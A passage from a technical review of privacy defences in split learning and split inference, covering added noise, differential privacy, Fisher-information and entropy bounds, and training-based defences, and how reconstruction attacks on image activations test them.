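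- **Find the floor.** Train the same decoder on random positions.
- **Scramble the input.** Discard any attack that does as well on scrambled messages as on real ones.
- **Add auxiliary data until the score stops rising.** If it is still rising when the images run out, the result is a lower bound on the leak.
- **Measure identity directly.** For faces, report the re-identification rate as well as SSIM.
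- **Compare systems at equal accuracy.** On TinyImageNet, at an accuracy of about 45%, Hoefler and colleagues' decoder reached an SSIM of 0.481 from positions alone, 0.499 from sparse activations and 0.538 from full activations rounded to 4 bits. Retraining the server part for each kind of message would make the comparison fairer, because an unchanged server part may fail to use information that an attacker can still recover.

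## Adding noise and proving bounds on reconstruction

If the activation is only compressed, the same photograph always produces the same numbers, so an attacker can test a guess by looking for a perfect match. Adding random noise just before sending the activation makes this test unreliable. The noise also lets researchers prove limits on reconstruction, although these limits depend on the proof's assumptions about the attacker.

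### Noise on a finished network

In the simplest version, the client adds a fresh random number to each entry of the activation, which it can do without the server's cooperation. Titcombe and colleagues drew these numbers from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a scale *b* that sets the typical size of the noise. They then used a trained decoder to reconstruct the input images of a digit classifier. At *b* = 0.1 the reconstructions were almost complete, at 0.5 they kept the broad shape of the digit, and at 1.0 they were unrecognisable.

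They judged these reconstructions by eye, on very simple images. The value of *b* means little by itself, because a client part that outputs numbers ten times as large needs ten times the noise for the same protection. When the noise was present during training, accuracy stayed at about 98.2% even at *b* = 0.5, but the client part may have learned to produce larger activations, which would reduce the noise's effect for an attacker as much as for the server.

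### Learning where noise does the least harm

A network tolerates noise in some parts of the activation better than in others. Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2019), in *Shredder*, used gradient descent to find noise that the server part can tolerate. They left all the network's weights alone and trained only a noise array *n*, with one number per entry of the activation, to minimise

task error − *α* Σ |*n*<sub>i</sub>|.

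The second term rewards large noise, and *α* sets how much accuracy to give up for it. Once the array is good enough, the method fits a Laplace distribution to its values and records their order (which entry is largest, which is second largest, and so on). It repeats this until it has 20 distributions, each with its own order. For each input, the client picks one of the 20, draws new values from it and arranges them in the recorded order.

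This reduced the estimated mutual information between input and activation by an average of 74.7% and accuracy by 1.58% across six networks. *Cloak*, the method in *Not All Features Are Equal* (2020), similarly looks for features of the data that the prediction does not need and suppresses them before sending the data.

Shredder's noise is much less random than it appears. If a client draws 16,384 Laplace values and sorts them, the sorted list is nearly the same every time. An attacker who has the 20 recorded orders and distributions can therefore predict the noise for each one, subtract it, and keep whichever of the 20 results looks most like a real activation. With 16,384 values, this would remove more than 99% of the noise's variance. Mireshghallah and colleagues give the attacker the client part's weights and unlimited computing power, but they assume the server is unaware of the noise.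 In practice, the company that runs the server would probably be the one to learn the noise, because this requires the server part's weights and the training data.

The mutual information figure also does not rule out attribute inference. It is an average over inputs, and a person's sex is only one bit, so a defence could remove three quarters of the information and leave that bit in place.

### Making any two inputs hard to tell apart

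Differential privacy replaces such averages with a worst-case promise. In its local form, where each person adds noise before sending anything, a randomised client part *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-private if, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′ and any set *S* of possible messages,

P(*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e<sup>*ε*</sup> P(*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*.

When *ε* is small, any photograph is nearly as likely as any other to produce a given message. The small number *δ* allows for rare failures of this guarantee.

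Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti (2024), in *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*, give the usual recipe for normally distributed noise. Its standard deviation is

*σ* = *s* √(2 ln(1.25/*δ*)) / *ε*,

where *s*, the sensitivity, is the largest distance between the activations of any two inputs. Suppose the smile detector's client scales down any activation longer than 1, so that two activations differ by at most 2. For *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0.00001, the noise on each number needs a standard deviation of 9.7. However the server weighs the 16,384 numbers, a smiling and an unsmiling face then differ by at most 2 against noise of 9.7, and a guess between the two is right at most 54% of the time.

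The trouble is that "any two inputs" includes two inputs that need different answers. If *K* classes are equally common and *δ* is negligible, nobody, including the server, can name the class from the message with an accuracy above

e<sup>*ε*</sup> / (e<sup>*ε*</sup> + *K* − 1).

The table compares this ceiling with results from Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues (2023), in *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release*. They compressed each image to a short list of numbers and made that list locally private. Without noise, accuracy was 91% on the digits and 72% on the faces, where the task had two classes.

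| *ε* | Digits: ceiling | Digits: achieved | Faces: ceiling | Faces: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 11% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 13% | 88% | 54% |
| 5 | 94% | 19% | 99% | 58% |
| 7 | 99% | 31% | 99.9% | 64% |

A client could reach the ceiling by computing the answer itself and randomly changing it some of the time, but then there would be no reason to split the network.

The ceiling also helps check published claims. Pham and colleagues report that digit accuracy fell from 99.2% to about 73% when all clients added noise for *ε* = 2, but no mechanism that guarantees *ε* = 2 for whole images can exceed 45%. Either the clients left the noise out when measuring accuracy, or the guarantee covers something smaller than an image, perhaps each number in the activation separately. To interpret "*ε* = 2" in a paper on split networks, a reader needs to know which inputs the definition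 compares.

When the guarantee covers whole images, it is the strongest available, because it limits every kind of inference. At *ε* = 1, an attacker who starts with no idea of a person's sex can guess it correctly at most 73% of the time, whatever generator or auxiliary data they use. The guarantee holds however the server processes the message. *Inference Privacy* (2024) proves the same property for its own definition of privacy for a single input.

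The guarantee weakens with repeated messages about the same face because an attacker can average out the fresh noise, much as repeated queries defeat PRIVEE. Ten independently noisy messages at *ε* = 1 add up to *ε* = 10, which raises the ceiling on the attacker's two-class accuracy to 99.995%. *Revisiting Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2025) likewise warns that an attacker may infer attributes over time from reports that are each private.

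### A weaker promise about pixels

A designer who cannot afford local differential privacy can aim for less and ask only that no attacker recover the pixels accurately. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, derive such a bound from Fisher information, which measures how strongly a message's probabilities respond to small changes in the input. If the client adds normal noise of standard deviation *σ*, the Fisher information is the matrix

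*I*(*x*) = *J*<sup>T</sup>*J* / *σ*²,

where *J* contains the rate at which each number in the activation changes with each pixel. For an image with *d* values, diagonal Fisher information leakage, or dFIL, is the trace of this matrix divided by *d*. A classical result called the Cramér–Rao bound then gives

expected MSE ≥ 1 / dFIL.

Suppose the client part multiplies every pixel by 2 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Every rate of change is 2, so dFIL is 2² / 0.5² = 16 and the MSE is at least 1/16 = 0.0625. With pixels from 0 to 1, that is a PSNR of about 12 dB. The attacker can reach this limit by halving each number received, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.25.

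If the client sends the same picture 100 times with fresh noise, the Fisher information is 100 times as large. The bound falls to 0.000625, or about 32 dB, and the attacker reaches it by averaging the copies. A camera that sends 30 activations a second while pointed at a still scene would provide 100 copies in just over three seconds. Reusing the same noise for the same picture would prevent this, but not if the picture changes slightly from frame to frame.

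The bound has three conditions:

- The message must be random. A client part without noise has no finite dFIL.
- The client part must be smooth. Maeng and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, a rounded version of it, and max-pooling with average pooling.
- The attack must be unbiased, meaning that its reconstructions of any given image, averaged over the noise, equal that image.

An earlier paper, *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022), ran an unbiased attack on a small network and found that the attack's error never fell below the bound.

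### Attackers who already know something

Real attackers have no reason to use unbiased estimators. In the example, suppose pixel values vary around a known average with a standard deviation of 0.2. An attacker who ignores the activation and always guesses the average has an MSE of 0.04, which is below the minimum of 0.0625 for unbiased estimators. Attacks that use total variation, trained decoders or face generators are biased in the same way.

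Maeng and colleagues therefore use a second classical result, the van Trees inequality, which adds a term for prior knowledge:

average MSE ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + *P*).

*P* measures how sharply the probability of an image changes as its pixels change. If the pixels are independent and normally distributed with variance *τ*², then *P* = 1/*τ*². In the example, *P* is 25, so the bound becomes 1 / (16 + 25) = 0.024, or about 16 dB. An attacker reaches this bound by moving each estimate about 60% of the way towards the average. After 100 copies the bound is 1 / (1,600 + 25), still about 32 dB, because the messages now provide much more information than the prior.

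The new bound held against every attack they tried on artificial data with a known distribution, while the older one failed against an attack that used the prior. Photographs are harder because nobody knows their distribution, so *P* has to be estimated from examples. On CIFAR-10, the estimated bound held when they first blurred the distribution by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the images themselves. When they reduced the standard deviation to 0.01, an attack got below the bound. They suggest that natural images lie close to a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, where the estimate becomes unreliable. They recommend treating the bound as a guideline for real photographs.

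This weakness matters most against diffusion and flow-based attacks, which use the best available models of what photographs look like. The activation in the worked example is a brighter picture covered in grain, and diffusion models learn by removing grain from pictures. Real client parts are more complicated, but FIA-Flow still recovered many recognisable objects from noisy activations without retraining on them. Tests of any noise defence should include a retrained attacker of this kind that receives several messages about the same scene.

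### What Fisher noise costs

Fisher noise reduces accuracy much less than differential privacy does because the client can use the actual network and image to calculate how much noise to add. When Maeng and colleagues guaranteed an MSE of at least 0.01 against unbiased attacks on a ResNet-18, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 33% with differential privacy and 87.5% with Fisher noise.

For stronger protection, they then trained the network with the noise present, compressed the activation into a few channels, and added a penalty that keeps the activation large relative to the noise required. Accuracy without noise was 92.7%.

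| Cut | Noise only, 1/dFIL = 10 | With the changes, 1/dFIL = 10 | With the changes, 1/dFIL = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.7% | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| Middle | 22.1% | 91.4% | 84.3% |
| Late | 78.5% | 92.4% | 87.6% |

The bound with a prior makes this setting easier to understand, because an MSE of 10 is far worse than guessing the average image. If the pixels were normally distributed with variance 1, this bound would be 1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.91, so the activation could reduce the error of a blind guess by at most 9%. Real images have a larger *P*, so the attacker's error could be much lower than 0.91, though mostly because of what the attacker already knew.

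A low dFIL means that the activation adds little to an attacker's knowledge of individual pixel values, on average over people and over the image. An attacker may still reconstruct one person's face, or one part of a face, better than average. The bound also does not limit what an attacker already knows, so someone who has the victim's photograph can "reconstruct" it perfectly.

The bound on reconstruction error does not cover attribute inference, as Maeng and colleagues note. In the first example, each pixel is uncertain by 0.25. But if 1,000 pixels of cheek have roughly the same colour, the attacker can average them and determine that colour to within about 0.25 / √1,000 = 0.008. The activation therefore reveals skin tone almost perfectly, even though an unbiased attacker can reconstruct only a 12 dB image from it. The face may also be identifiable, since people can often recognise a face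 in a very grainy image.

### From uncertainty to error

Other bounds start from the amount of information in the activation. Suppose an attacker knows that the victim's picture is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, which takes 10 bits to specify, and the activation supplies 4 bits. By a result called Fano's inequality, the attacker picks the wrong candidate at least

1 − (4 + 1) / 10 = 50%

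of the time. If the candidates are all far apart, this also means a large pixel error. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) bounds reconstruction error this way, assuming that all inputs are equally likely. Photographs are not, and four bits are more than enough to reveal a person's sex and rough age.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, use the conditional entropy *H*(*x* | *z*), which measures how uncertain the image *x* remains once the attacker has the activation *z*. They prove that, for any attacker,

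expected MSE ≥ (1 / 2πe) exp(2*H*(*x* | *z*) / *d*).

If the pixels, given the activation, are independent and normally distributed with variance *v*, the right-hand side equals *v*. The proof assumes nothing about bias, because the entropy already accounts for everything the attacker could know about the images in advance.

Calculating *H*(*x* | *z*) directly is impractical. It equals the entropy of the images before the attacker sees anything, *H*(*x*), minus the information that gets through the noise. To limit the second part, Xia and colleagues describe the noiseless activations as a mixture of normal clusters, with roughly three clusters for each class. If cluster *i* contains a share *π*<sub>i</sub> of the activations and has covariance *Σ*<sub>i</sub>, and the noise has covariance *Σ*<sub>p</sub>, the information is at most

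Σ<sub>i</sub> *π*<sub>i</sub> [−ln *π*<sub>i</sub> + ½ ln(|*Σ*<sub>i</sub> + *Σ*<sub>p</sub>| / |*Σ*<sub>p</sub>|)].

Their method, conditional entropy maximisation (CEM), adds this quantity to the training loss. In one dimension, a cluster with variance 0.75 and noise with variance 0.25 contribute ½ ln 4 = 0.69 to the sum, apart from the *π* term. If training shrinks the cluster's variance to 0.25, the contribution falls to 0.35. Pictures of the same class then have more similar activations, and the noise hides more of the differences between them.

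CEM can be added to other defences. The table shows results on FaceScrub for a VGG-11 network cut after two convolutional layers. The attacker had full access to the network and its training data, and used them to train a decoder. The last column converts the MSE to PSNR.

| Defence | Task accuracy | Attack MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 0.0011 | 29.6 dB |
| Narrow layer with 8 channels | 85.1% | 0.0025 | 26.0 dB |
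| Narrow layer + CEM | 85.0% | 0.0035 | 24.6 dB |
| PATROL | 79.2% | 0.0118 | 19.3 dB |
| PATROL + CEM | 79.9% | 0.0185 | 17.3 dB |
| Noise + adversarial training | 80.1% | 0.0155 | 18.1 dB |
| Noise + adversarial training + CEM | 80.3% | 0.0211 | 16.8 dB |

Across the seven defences tested, CEM raised the average error on new faces by 40%, or 1.5 dB, with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet the increases were 13% and 18%, or 0.5 and 0.7 dB. CEM looks worth adding because it has so few drawbacks, but most of the protection came from the defences it was added to.

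None of these figures is a guaranteed minimum. Xia and colleagues could not calculate *H*(*x*) for real images, so they substituted a fixed value and called the resulting entropy "relative". Relative entropy can be used to rank two versions of a network, but it doesn't guarantee that an attacker's error will stay above 0.02. The ranking also depends on how well normally distributed clusters describe the activations. Xia and colleagues tested attacks that used a decoder and a generative adversarial network, and a diffusion or flow-based attack might recover more recognisable images.

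For a face, the user learns only that pixel-level reconstruction has become somewhat harder. Identity is even less protected, because each class in this task is one person. An ideal CEM activation would hide the lighting and pose but still reveal the victim's identity.

### Hiding a face among similar faces

Local differential privacy fails because it requires hiding a smiling face among all possible images, while the guarantee of Singh and colleagues covers only similar ones. Their definition keeps the same inequality but applies it only when *x* and *x*′ are within a distance *R* of each other. They measure this distance on a compressed version of the image, with 8 numbers for a digit and 10 for a face, because distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of resemblance.

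The method is "post hoc" in that it adds the guarantee to a client part that someone has already trained. The noise has to match how quickly the client part's output can change near the user's image. Calibrating it directly to each image would leak information, since the noise level itself would depend on the image. The client therefore follows a procedure called propose-test-release:

1. Propose a limit Δ on the rate of change. Singh and colleagues used the average over the training images plus three standard deviations.
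2. Find the largest neighbourhood of the image in which the rate stays below Δ, and take half its radius.
3. Add noise to that radius. If the result is too small, send nothing.
4. Otherwise, send the output with Laplace noise of scale Δ/*ε*.

The noise in step 3 is necessary because a refusal also reveals something about the image. The paper proves that the whole procedure satisfies the definition with 2*ε* in place of *ε* and *δ*/2 in place of *δ*.

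On the digits, the best version reached 51% accuracy at *ε* = 1, 75% at 2 and 89% at 5. On the faces it reached 65%, 69% and 72%, compared with 73% without noise. These accuracies are far higher than those under local differential privacy, but the same *ε* now gives a much weaker guarantee. For two faces 10*R* apart, the factor e<sup>*ε*</sup> grows to e<sup>10*ε*</sup>, which is about 22,000 at *ε* = 1. The experiments also used *δ* = 0.05. If the proposed limit is wrong for some image, the client still sends the activation 2.5% of the time, which is a high failure rate for a system with millions of users.

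Singh and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct the protected faces. With the *R* of 0.1 used in the accuracy tests, SSIM rose only from 0.48 at *ε* = 1 to 0.52 at *ε* = 10. The client probably removed most of the detail when it reduced each face to ten numbers, before adding any noise. The PSNR values in the same tests are above 60 dB, which would normally mean a near-perfect copy, but they appear to combine errors on a 0-to-1 scale with a maximum pixel value of 255. With a maximum of 1, the MSE of 0.029 at *ε* = 1 gives a PSNR of about 15 dB.

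A user may conclude that it will be hard for the server to tell their face from others within *R*. Those may be faces of other people or just other pictures of the same person, depending on the compressed representation, so the definition alone does not guarantee anonymity. It also does not hide sex, race or age unless faces that differ in these respects are within *R* of one another. Singh and colleagues chose *R* by looking at which training images had similar representations. Hiding an attribute would require a much larger *R*, with more noise and lower accuracy.

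The calculation in step 2 works only for networks with ReLU, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is another reason for compressing a face to ten numbers. Even with ten inputs, it took 3.5 seconds per face on an ordinary processor. Images unlike the training data are the most likely to fail the test, so the faces the system refuses to process may be those of people poorly represented in that data.

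## Training the client part to resist reconstruction

Added noise and compression alter an activation after the client part computes it. A defender can instead change the client part's weights so that its activations are harder to turn back into images. The defender usually either adds a leakage penalty to the training loss, as attribute censoring and forward-backward splitting do, or retrains the layers after a change such as removing positional embeddings. Computing the penalty requires a way to estimate leakage during training.

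### Weakening the link between images and activations

Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, penalise distance correlation. This statistic is high when images that differ a lot also have activations that differ a lot. For a batch of images, the client calculates it as follows:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of images, and between every pair of activations. This gives two square tables.
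2. From each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table. Call the resulting entries *A*<sub>ij</sub> for the images and *B*<sub>ij</sub> for the activations.
3. Compute DCOR = √[ Σ *A*<sub>ij</sub>*B*<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ *A*<sub>ij</sub>² · Σ *B*<sub>ij</sub>²) ].

The result is 1 if the activations keep all the distances between images in proportion, and close to 0 for a large batch in which the two sets of distances are unrelated. Training then minimises

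*α*<sub>1</sub> DCOR(*x*, *z*) + *α*<sub>2</sub> (task error).

The client needs no second network for this. It can also train alone before it sends anything, so that the first activations leak less.

In one test, NoPeek lowered the distance correlation from 0.6 to 0.22. Vepakomma and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on UTKFace to predict age, race and gender, then trained a new decoder on the defended activations. The network was 82% accurate, and most reconstructed faces looked unidentifiable and close to the average face. The researchers judged the reconstructions by eye and acknowledge that a better decoder may exist.

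An activation can be easy to invert even when its distance correlation with the input is low. Suppose four plain grey images have brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the client sends the codes 2, 4, 1 and 3 instead of the brightness values. The distance correlation falls from 1 to 0.62, but an attacker with a table of the four codes can still recover the brightness exactly. With thousands of brightness levels coded in random order, the distance correlation would be close to 0, and an attacker with the full table could still recover every level.

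Ordinary training is unlikely to produce activations that have a low distance correlation with the input but are easy to decode. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a malicious server can design such activations, then use false gradients to make the client part produce them. The client's penalty does not prevent this, because these activations already keep the penalty low.

NoPeek also leaves the client part easy to copy. Erdoğan and colleagues ran UnSplit against a three-layer client part trained with the penalty. The reconstructions became worse, but the copied client part performed the task as well as the original. Titcombe and colleagues combined NoPeek with noise and found that the same noise reduced accuracy more when the penalty was heavier. They suggest that this is because the penalty packs the activations closer together.

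### Training against a simulated decoder

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2022), in *ResSFL*, estimate leakage by attacking the client part while it trains. Their defence is for split federated learning, in which many clients train copies of the client part in parallel and average the copies after each pass through the data. With a simulated decoder *D*, the objective is

min<sub>client, server</sub> max<sub>D</sub> [ task error + *λ* SSIM(*D*(*f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*)), *x*) ].

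As in adversarial censoring, training alternates between improving *D* and adjusting the client part so that *D* fails.

Simulating a decoder strong enough to be useful takes a lot of computation. The largest one took 76 million operations per image, over three times as many as the client part. Resistance also develops slowly, so activations from early training leak information about the images. Li and colleagues therefore have one powerful machine train a client part on a public task against the largest decoder, with a narrow layer that reduces the activation to 8 channels. The clients start from those weights and adapt them to their own task with the smallest decoder, which they update only every fifth step.

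The table shows results for a VGG-11 network cut after two layers. The powerful machine had trained the client part on CIFAR-10, and the attacker used the best of four decoders.

| Clients' data | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, ResSFL | Attack MSE, undefended | Attack MSE, ResSFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 67.5% | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.1% | 96.0% | 0.007 | 0.045 |
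| FaceScrub | 82.2% | 65.2% | 0.005 | 0.021 |

The defence hurt performance slightly on objects and house numbers but severely on faces. On handwritten digits, the attack's MSE was only 0.003 even with the defence, so the resistance does not always transfer to new data. The CIFAR-100 reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.547 despite the tenfold rise in pixel error, well above the 0.3 that He et al. treated as unrecognisable.

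Xia and colleagues later compared both defences under the same conditions, using the fully informed attacker from their CEM tests. Each cell shows task accuracy and the decoder's MSE on new images. Every defended network had a narrow layer with 8 channels.

| Dataset | No defence | Narrow layer only | Distance correlation | ResSFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9%, 0.0014 | 90.9%, 0.0041 | 89.5%, 0.0082 | 89.7%, 0.0240 |
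| TinyImageNet | 53.7%, 0.0022 | 52.8%, 0.0103 | 51.8%, 0.0145 | 52.0%, 0.0172 |
| FaceScrub | 86.7%, 0.0011 | 85.1%, 0.0025 | 83.4%, 0.0038 | 79.6%, 0.0112 |

On object images, ResSFL resisted reconstruction better than distance correlation at similar accuracy. On faces, its extra protection came with a loss of almost four points of accuracy. With distance correlation, the FaceScrub images could still be reconstructed quite accurately, with an MSE of 0.0038 (a PSNR of about 24 dB).

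### Obfuscating activations with a diffusion model

Shiranthika and Saeedi (2026), in *DiffusedSplitFed*, protect networks that outline structures in medical images. They use the U-shaped arrangement, so activations cross the division twice. In the simplest version, called V3, each crossing works like this:

1. Draw a random noise level *t* between 1 and 1,000.
2. Mix the activation *z* with normal noise *ε* to get √*a*<sub>t</sub> *z* + √(1 − *a*<sub>t</sub>) *ε*, where *a*<sub>t</sub> falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* rises.
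3. Run a denoising network once to estimate the original activation, and send the estimate.

Training minimises the segmentation error plus half the squared difference between *z* and its estimate at each crossing. Version V2 also blends in an average activation from a separate set of reference images, and V1 adds a noisy encoding of the correct outline.

The next table compares V3 with the undefended system. Segmentation quality is the area where the predicted and correct outlines overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Shiranthika and Saeedi report one set of attack results for V2 and V3 together.

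| Images | Segmentation quality | Attack PSNR | Attack SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.887 → 0.903 | 20.8 → 16.2 dB | 0.845 → 0.692 |
| Embryos | 0.887 → 0.898 | 20.2 → 17.5 dB | 0.762 → 0.537 |
| Ultrasound scans | 0.878 → 0.886 | 17.5 → 15.6 dB | 0.754 → 0.682 |

V3 did not reduce accuracy and needed only about 11% more computation. V1 needed more than twice the original computation and protected the images less.

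The protection may not last through training, though. Nothing in the loss penalises reconstruction, and the denoising network learns to restore the activation that the noise was meant to hide. Shiranthika and Saeedi attacked only activations saved in the first of ten rounds, when the denoiser had had little training. A later activation could well leak more. The server also receives differently noised versions of each image as training continues, and the attack did not combine them. The tests that Shiranthika and Saeedi say they have not done include other decoder architectures and attackers who know the denoiser's weights. They compared V3's segmentation quality with that of ordinary Gaussian noise but did not attack the activations with Gaussian noise, so it is unclear whether the diffusion model protects better than Gaussian noise.

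### Removing what people see

*InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, AAAI 2026) presents a three-stage defence for split inference, meant for devices too weak to run more than a layer or two.

First, the client divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients, as JPEG compression does. It deletes the strongest ones, which mostly describe broad areas of light and colour, and keeps the fine detail. The client part then trains with the loss

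task error + *λ* (1/*N*) Σ ‖*z*<sub>i</sub> − *z*<sub>j</sub>‖²,

where *z*<sub>j</sub> is the activation of another image drawn at random. This pulls the activations of different images together. Finally, the client adds normal noise with standard deviation

*σ* = det(*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*)<sup>1/(2*d*)</sup> / (e<sup>*F*</sup> √(2πe)).

*J* contains the rates at which the activation changes with the *d* input values, as in the Fisher-information bound. *F* is the amount of leakage the designer will accept, so a lower *F* means more noise.

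With 54 of the 64 coefficients kept, a ResNet-18 reached 73.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the attack's MSE was 0.084. Keeping only 41 lowered accuracy to 69.1% and raised the MSE to 0.150. Pixels run from −1 to 1, which makes the MSE four times as large as on a scale of 0 to 1. An attacker who always guessed CIFAR-10's average colour would have an MSE of about 0.25, so the attack removed about two thirds of that error when 54 coefficients were kept.

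The method's theoretical guarantee depends on the noise, but removing the noise lowered the MSE only from 0.0843 to 0.0826. The formula also gives zero noise if *J* covers the whole image, as the paper defines it, because deleted coefficients do not affect the activation and the determinant is therefore zero. Deng and colleagues avoid the zero with an approximation, but the resulting noise is not exactly what the theory requires.

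### Beating a defence that resisted an ordinary decoder

A simulated decoder can expose only the leaks it can exploit. When Li and colleagues trained a client part against their weakest decoder, the decoder soon reconstructed so badly that the client part could learn little from it, and a stronger decoder could still reconstruct the inputs.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, built an attack for defended activations, called sensitive feature distillation. It adapts the de-censoring attack on attributes to whole images:

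1. Train an undefended copy of the network, called a shadow model, on auxiliary data.
2. Run each auxiliary photograph *x* through the defended client part to get *z*, and through the shadow model's first layers to get a clean activation *z*<sub>s</sub>.
3. Train a converter *T* to minimise ‖*T*(*z*) − *z*<sub>s</sub>‖².
4. Alternate this with training a decoder *g* to minimise ‖*g*(*T*(*z*)) − *x*‖².
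5. Run each victim's activation through the converter and then the decoder.

The attacker needs queries and similar photographs but not the client part's weights. The main test split a ResNet-50, trained to classify CelebA faces by gender, after its second block. Without a defence, an ordinary decoder reached an MSE of 0.010 and an SSIM of 0.785.

| Defence | MSE, ordinary decoder | MSE, distillation | SSIM, ordinary decoder | SSIM, distillation |
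|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a simulated decoder | 0.124 | 0.032 | 0.370 | 0.618 |
| Laplace noise | 0.172 | 0.090 | 0.289 | 0.500 |
| Dropout (90% of values set to zero at random) | 0.088 | 0.052 | 0.416 | 0.591 |

The attack reduced the error by 74%, 48% and 41% respectively. The ordinary decoder had also been trained on defended activations, so retraining a standard attack was not enough to find the leak. As in de-censoring, the converter only makes the leaked information easier to use. The biggest gain came against the defence that had been trained against a decoder.

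The shadow model does not have to match the target. When Yang and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 trained against a simulated decoder on CIFAR-10, an ordinary decoder reached an SSIM of 0.457. Distillation reached 0.678 with a VGG-16 shadow model and 0.671 with a ResNet-18, even though the ResNet-18 had only 61% accuracy on the task.

Distillation helped much less at deep cuts. After ResNet-50's final pooling layer, it reduced the error against the simulated-decoder defence by only 1.6%, and after the first fully connected layer it did slightly worse than the ordinary decoder. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest combining a deep cut with a strong defence, although this gives the client more work and lowers accuracy.

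### A test with retrained attackers

The following procedure applies to any defence that changes the client part.

1. **Retrain every attacker on defended activations.** Tell the attacker how the defence works, and include sensitive feature distillation. It requires little beyond training one more classifier.
2. **Vary the type and size of the decoder.** Li and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-100 network protected by distance correlation. Their smallest decoder had an MSE of 0.051 and their best had 0.019, so a test with the small one alone would have overstated the protection by more than 4 dB. Keep enlarging the decoder until the results stop improving.
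3. **Use both a search and a decoder.** On the last layer of an undefended CLIP network, Lei and colleagues found that a plain decoder had a better multi-scale SSIM than their diffusion-guided search (0.744 against 0.674), but the search had a much better LPIPS (0.186 against 0.362). The choice of search matters too. With NoPeek at its strongest setting, their search still reached a multi-scale SSIM of 0.447, while three older ones reached 0.227 at most.
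4. **Measure identity and attributes as well as pixels.** For faces, report the re-identification rate, and train attribute classifiers directly on the activations.
5. **Report the whole curve of accuracy against leakage.** Repeat the test at several strengths of the defence, and plot the result of the strongest attack at each one.

When two defences have similar accuracy, a stronger attack can change which one protects better. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the simulated-decoder defence had an accuracy of 79.8% at one setting, and dropout had 79.9% at one of its settings. Against an ordinary decoder, the simulated-decoder defence did better, with an SSIM of 0.457 compared with 0.537 for dropout. Against distillation, dropout did slightly better, with 0.653 compared with 0.678.

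### Applying the test to InfoDecom

Deng and colleagues carry out the fifth step best. They varied the strength of their own defence, InfoDecom, and of four others on two datasets, and plotted accuracy against reconstruction error for each. InfoDecom had the best curve on both datasets, but none of the other four defences trains against a simulated decoder. In Xia and colleagues' test, ResSFL kept 89.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an MSE of 0.024, while InfoDecom had 73.3% accuracy with an MSE of about 0.021 when converted to the same scale. The networks and cuts differ, so these figures are only a reason to compare the two defences directly.

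The attacker may have a copy of the client part and similar data, but the first step is hard to judge because the paper does not say whether a new decoder was trained on each defence's activations. The paper includes no distillation attack.

The evaluation omits the second and third steps. According to the appendix to *InfoDecom* (2025), the only attack tested was a decoder made of transposed convolutions. Deng and colleagues left out searches because earlier studies had found decoders more accurate, but those studies predate the diffusion-guided search. One result suggests that the decoder sometimes failed. On CelebA with 32 coefficients, its MSE was 1.10, and its images were plain red or blue. Always guessing mid-grey gives an MSE of at most 1 on this scale, so the result indicates a failed attack and is weak evidence about privacy.

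The fourth step is also missing, and it may matter most here. InfoDecom treats an image as private if people cannot recognise it, but its design relies on earlier findings that face-recognition networks work almost as well without many of the frequency coefficients. A network could therefore still identify a face that people cannot recognise.

Deng and colleagues describe their CelebA task as judging attractiveness, but the network was probably classifying gender, because their failed classifiers scored 61.35%, exactly the share of women in CelebA's standard test set. If so, the server could infer each person's gender from the protected activations with 96.9% accuracy, since the network was trained to do that.

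### When a higher cost is enough

Defenders can reply that a defence is worth having if it makes attacks harder, even without a guarantee. The evidence shows that these defences do make attacks harder. On CIFAR-10, PATROL raised the error of Xia and colleagues' fully informed attacker from 0.0014 to 0.0293, equivalent to a fall in peak signal-to-noise ratio from about 29 to 15 dB, and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Most of these defences also add little work for the client after training. InfoDecom is an exception, taking 6.6 milliseconds per image compared with 0.26 for the client part alone, though few users would notice the delay.

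Whether the extra difficulty deters an attacker depends on their access to the client part and how often they can reuse the attack. Someone who steals a batch of activations but cannot query the client part may be unable to train a decoder at all. The company that runs the server can usually make as many training pairs as it wants. It can train the stronger attack once and use it on every customer, so even a hundredfold increase in training cost would add very little per face.

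Training the client part to resist reconstruction is also adequate only if the images lose their value before attacks improve. Someone who records activations today can keep them until a better decoder appears, and the client cannot protect them again after sending them. That may be acceptable for a camera that counts free parking spaces, because yesterday's pictures are of little use to anyone. The defence is a poor choice for faces and medical scans, which can identify or embarrass a person decades later.

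## Encryption, secure hardware and several servers

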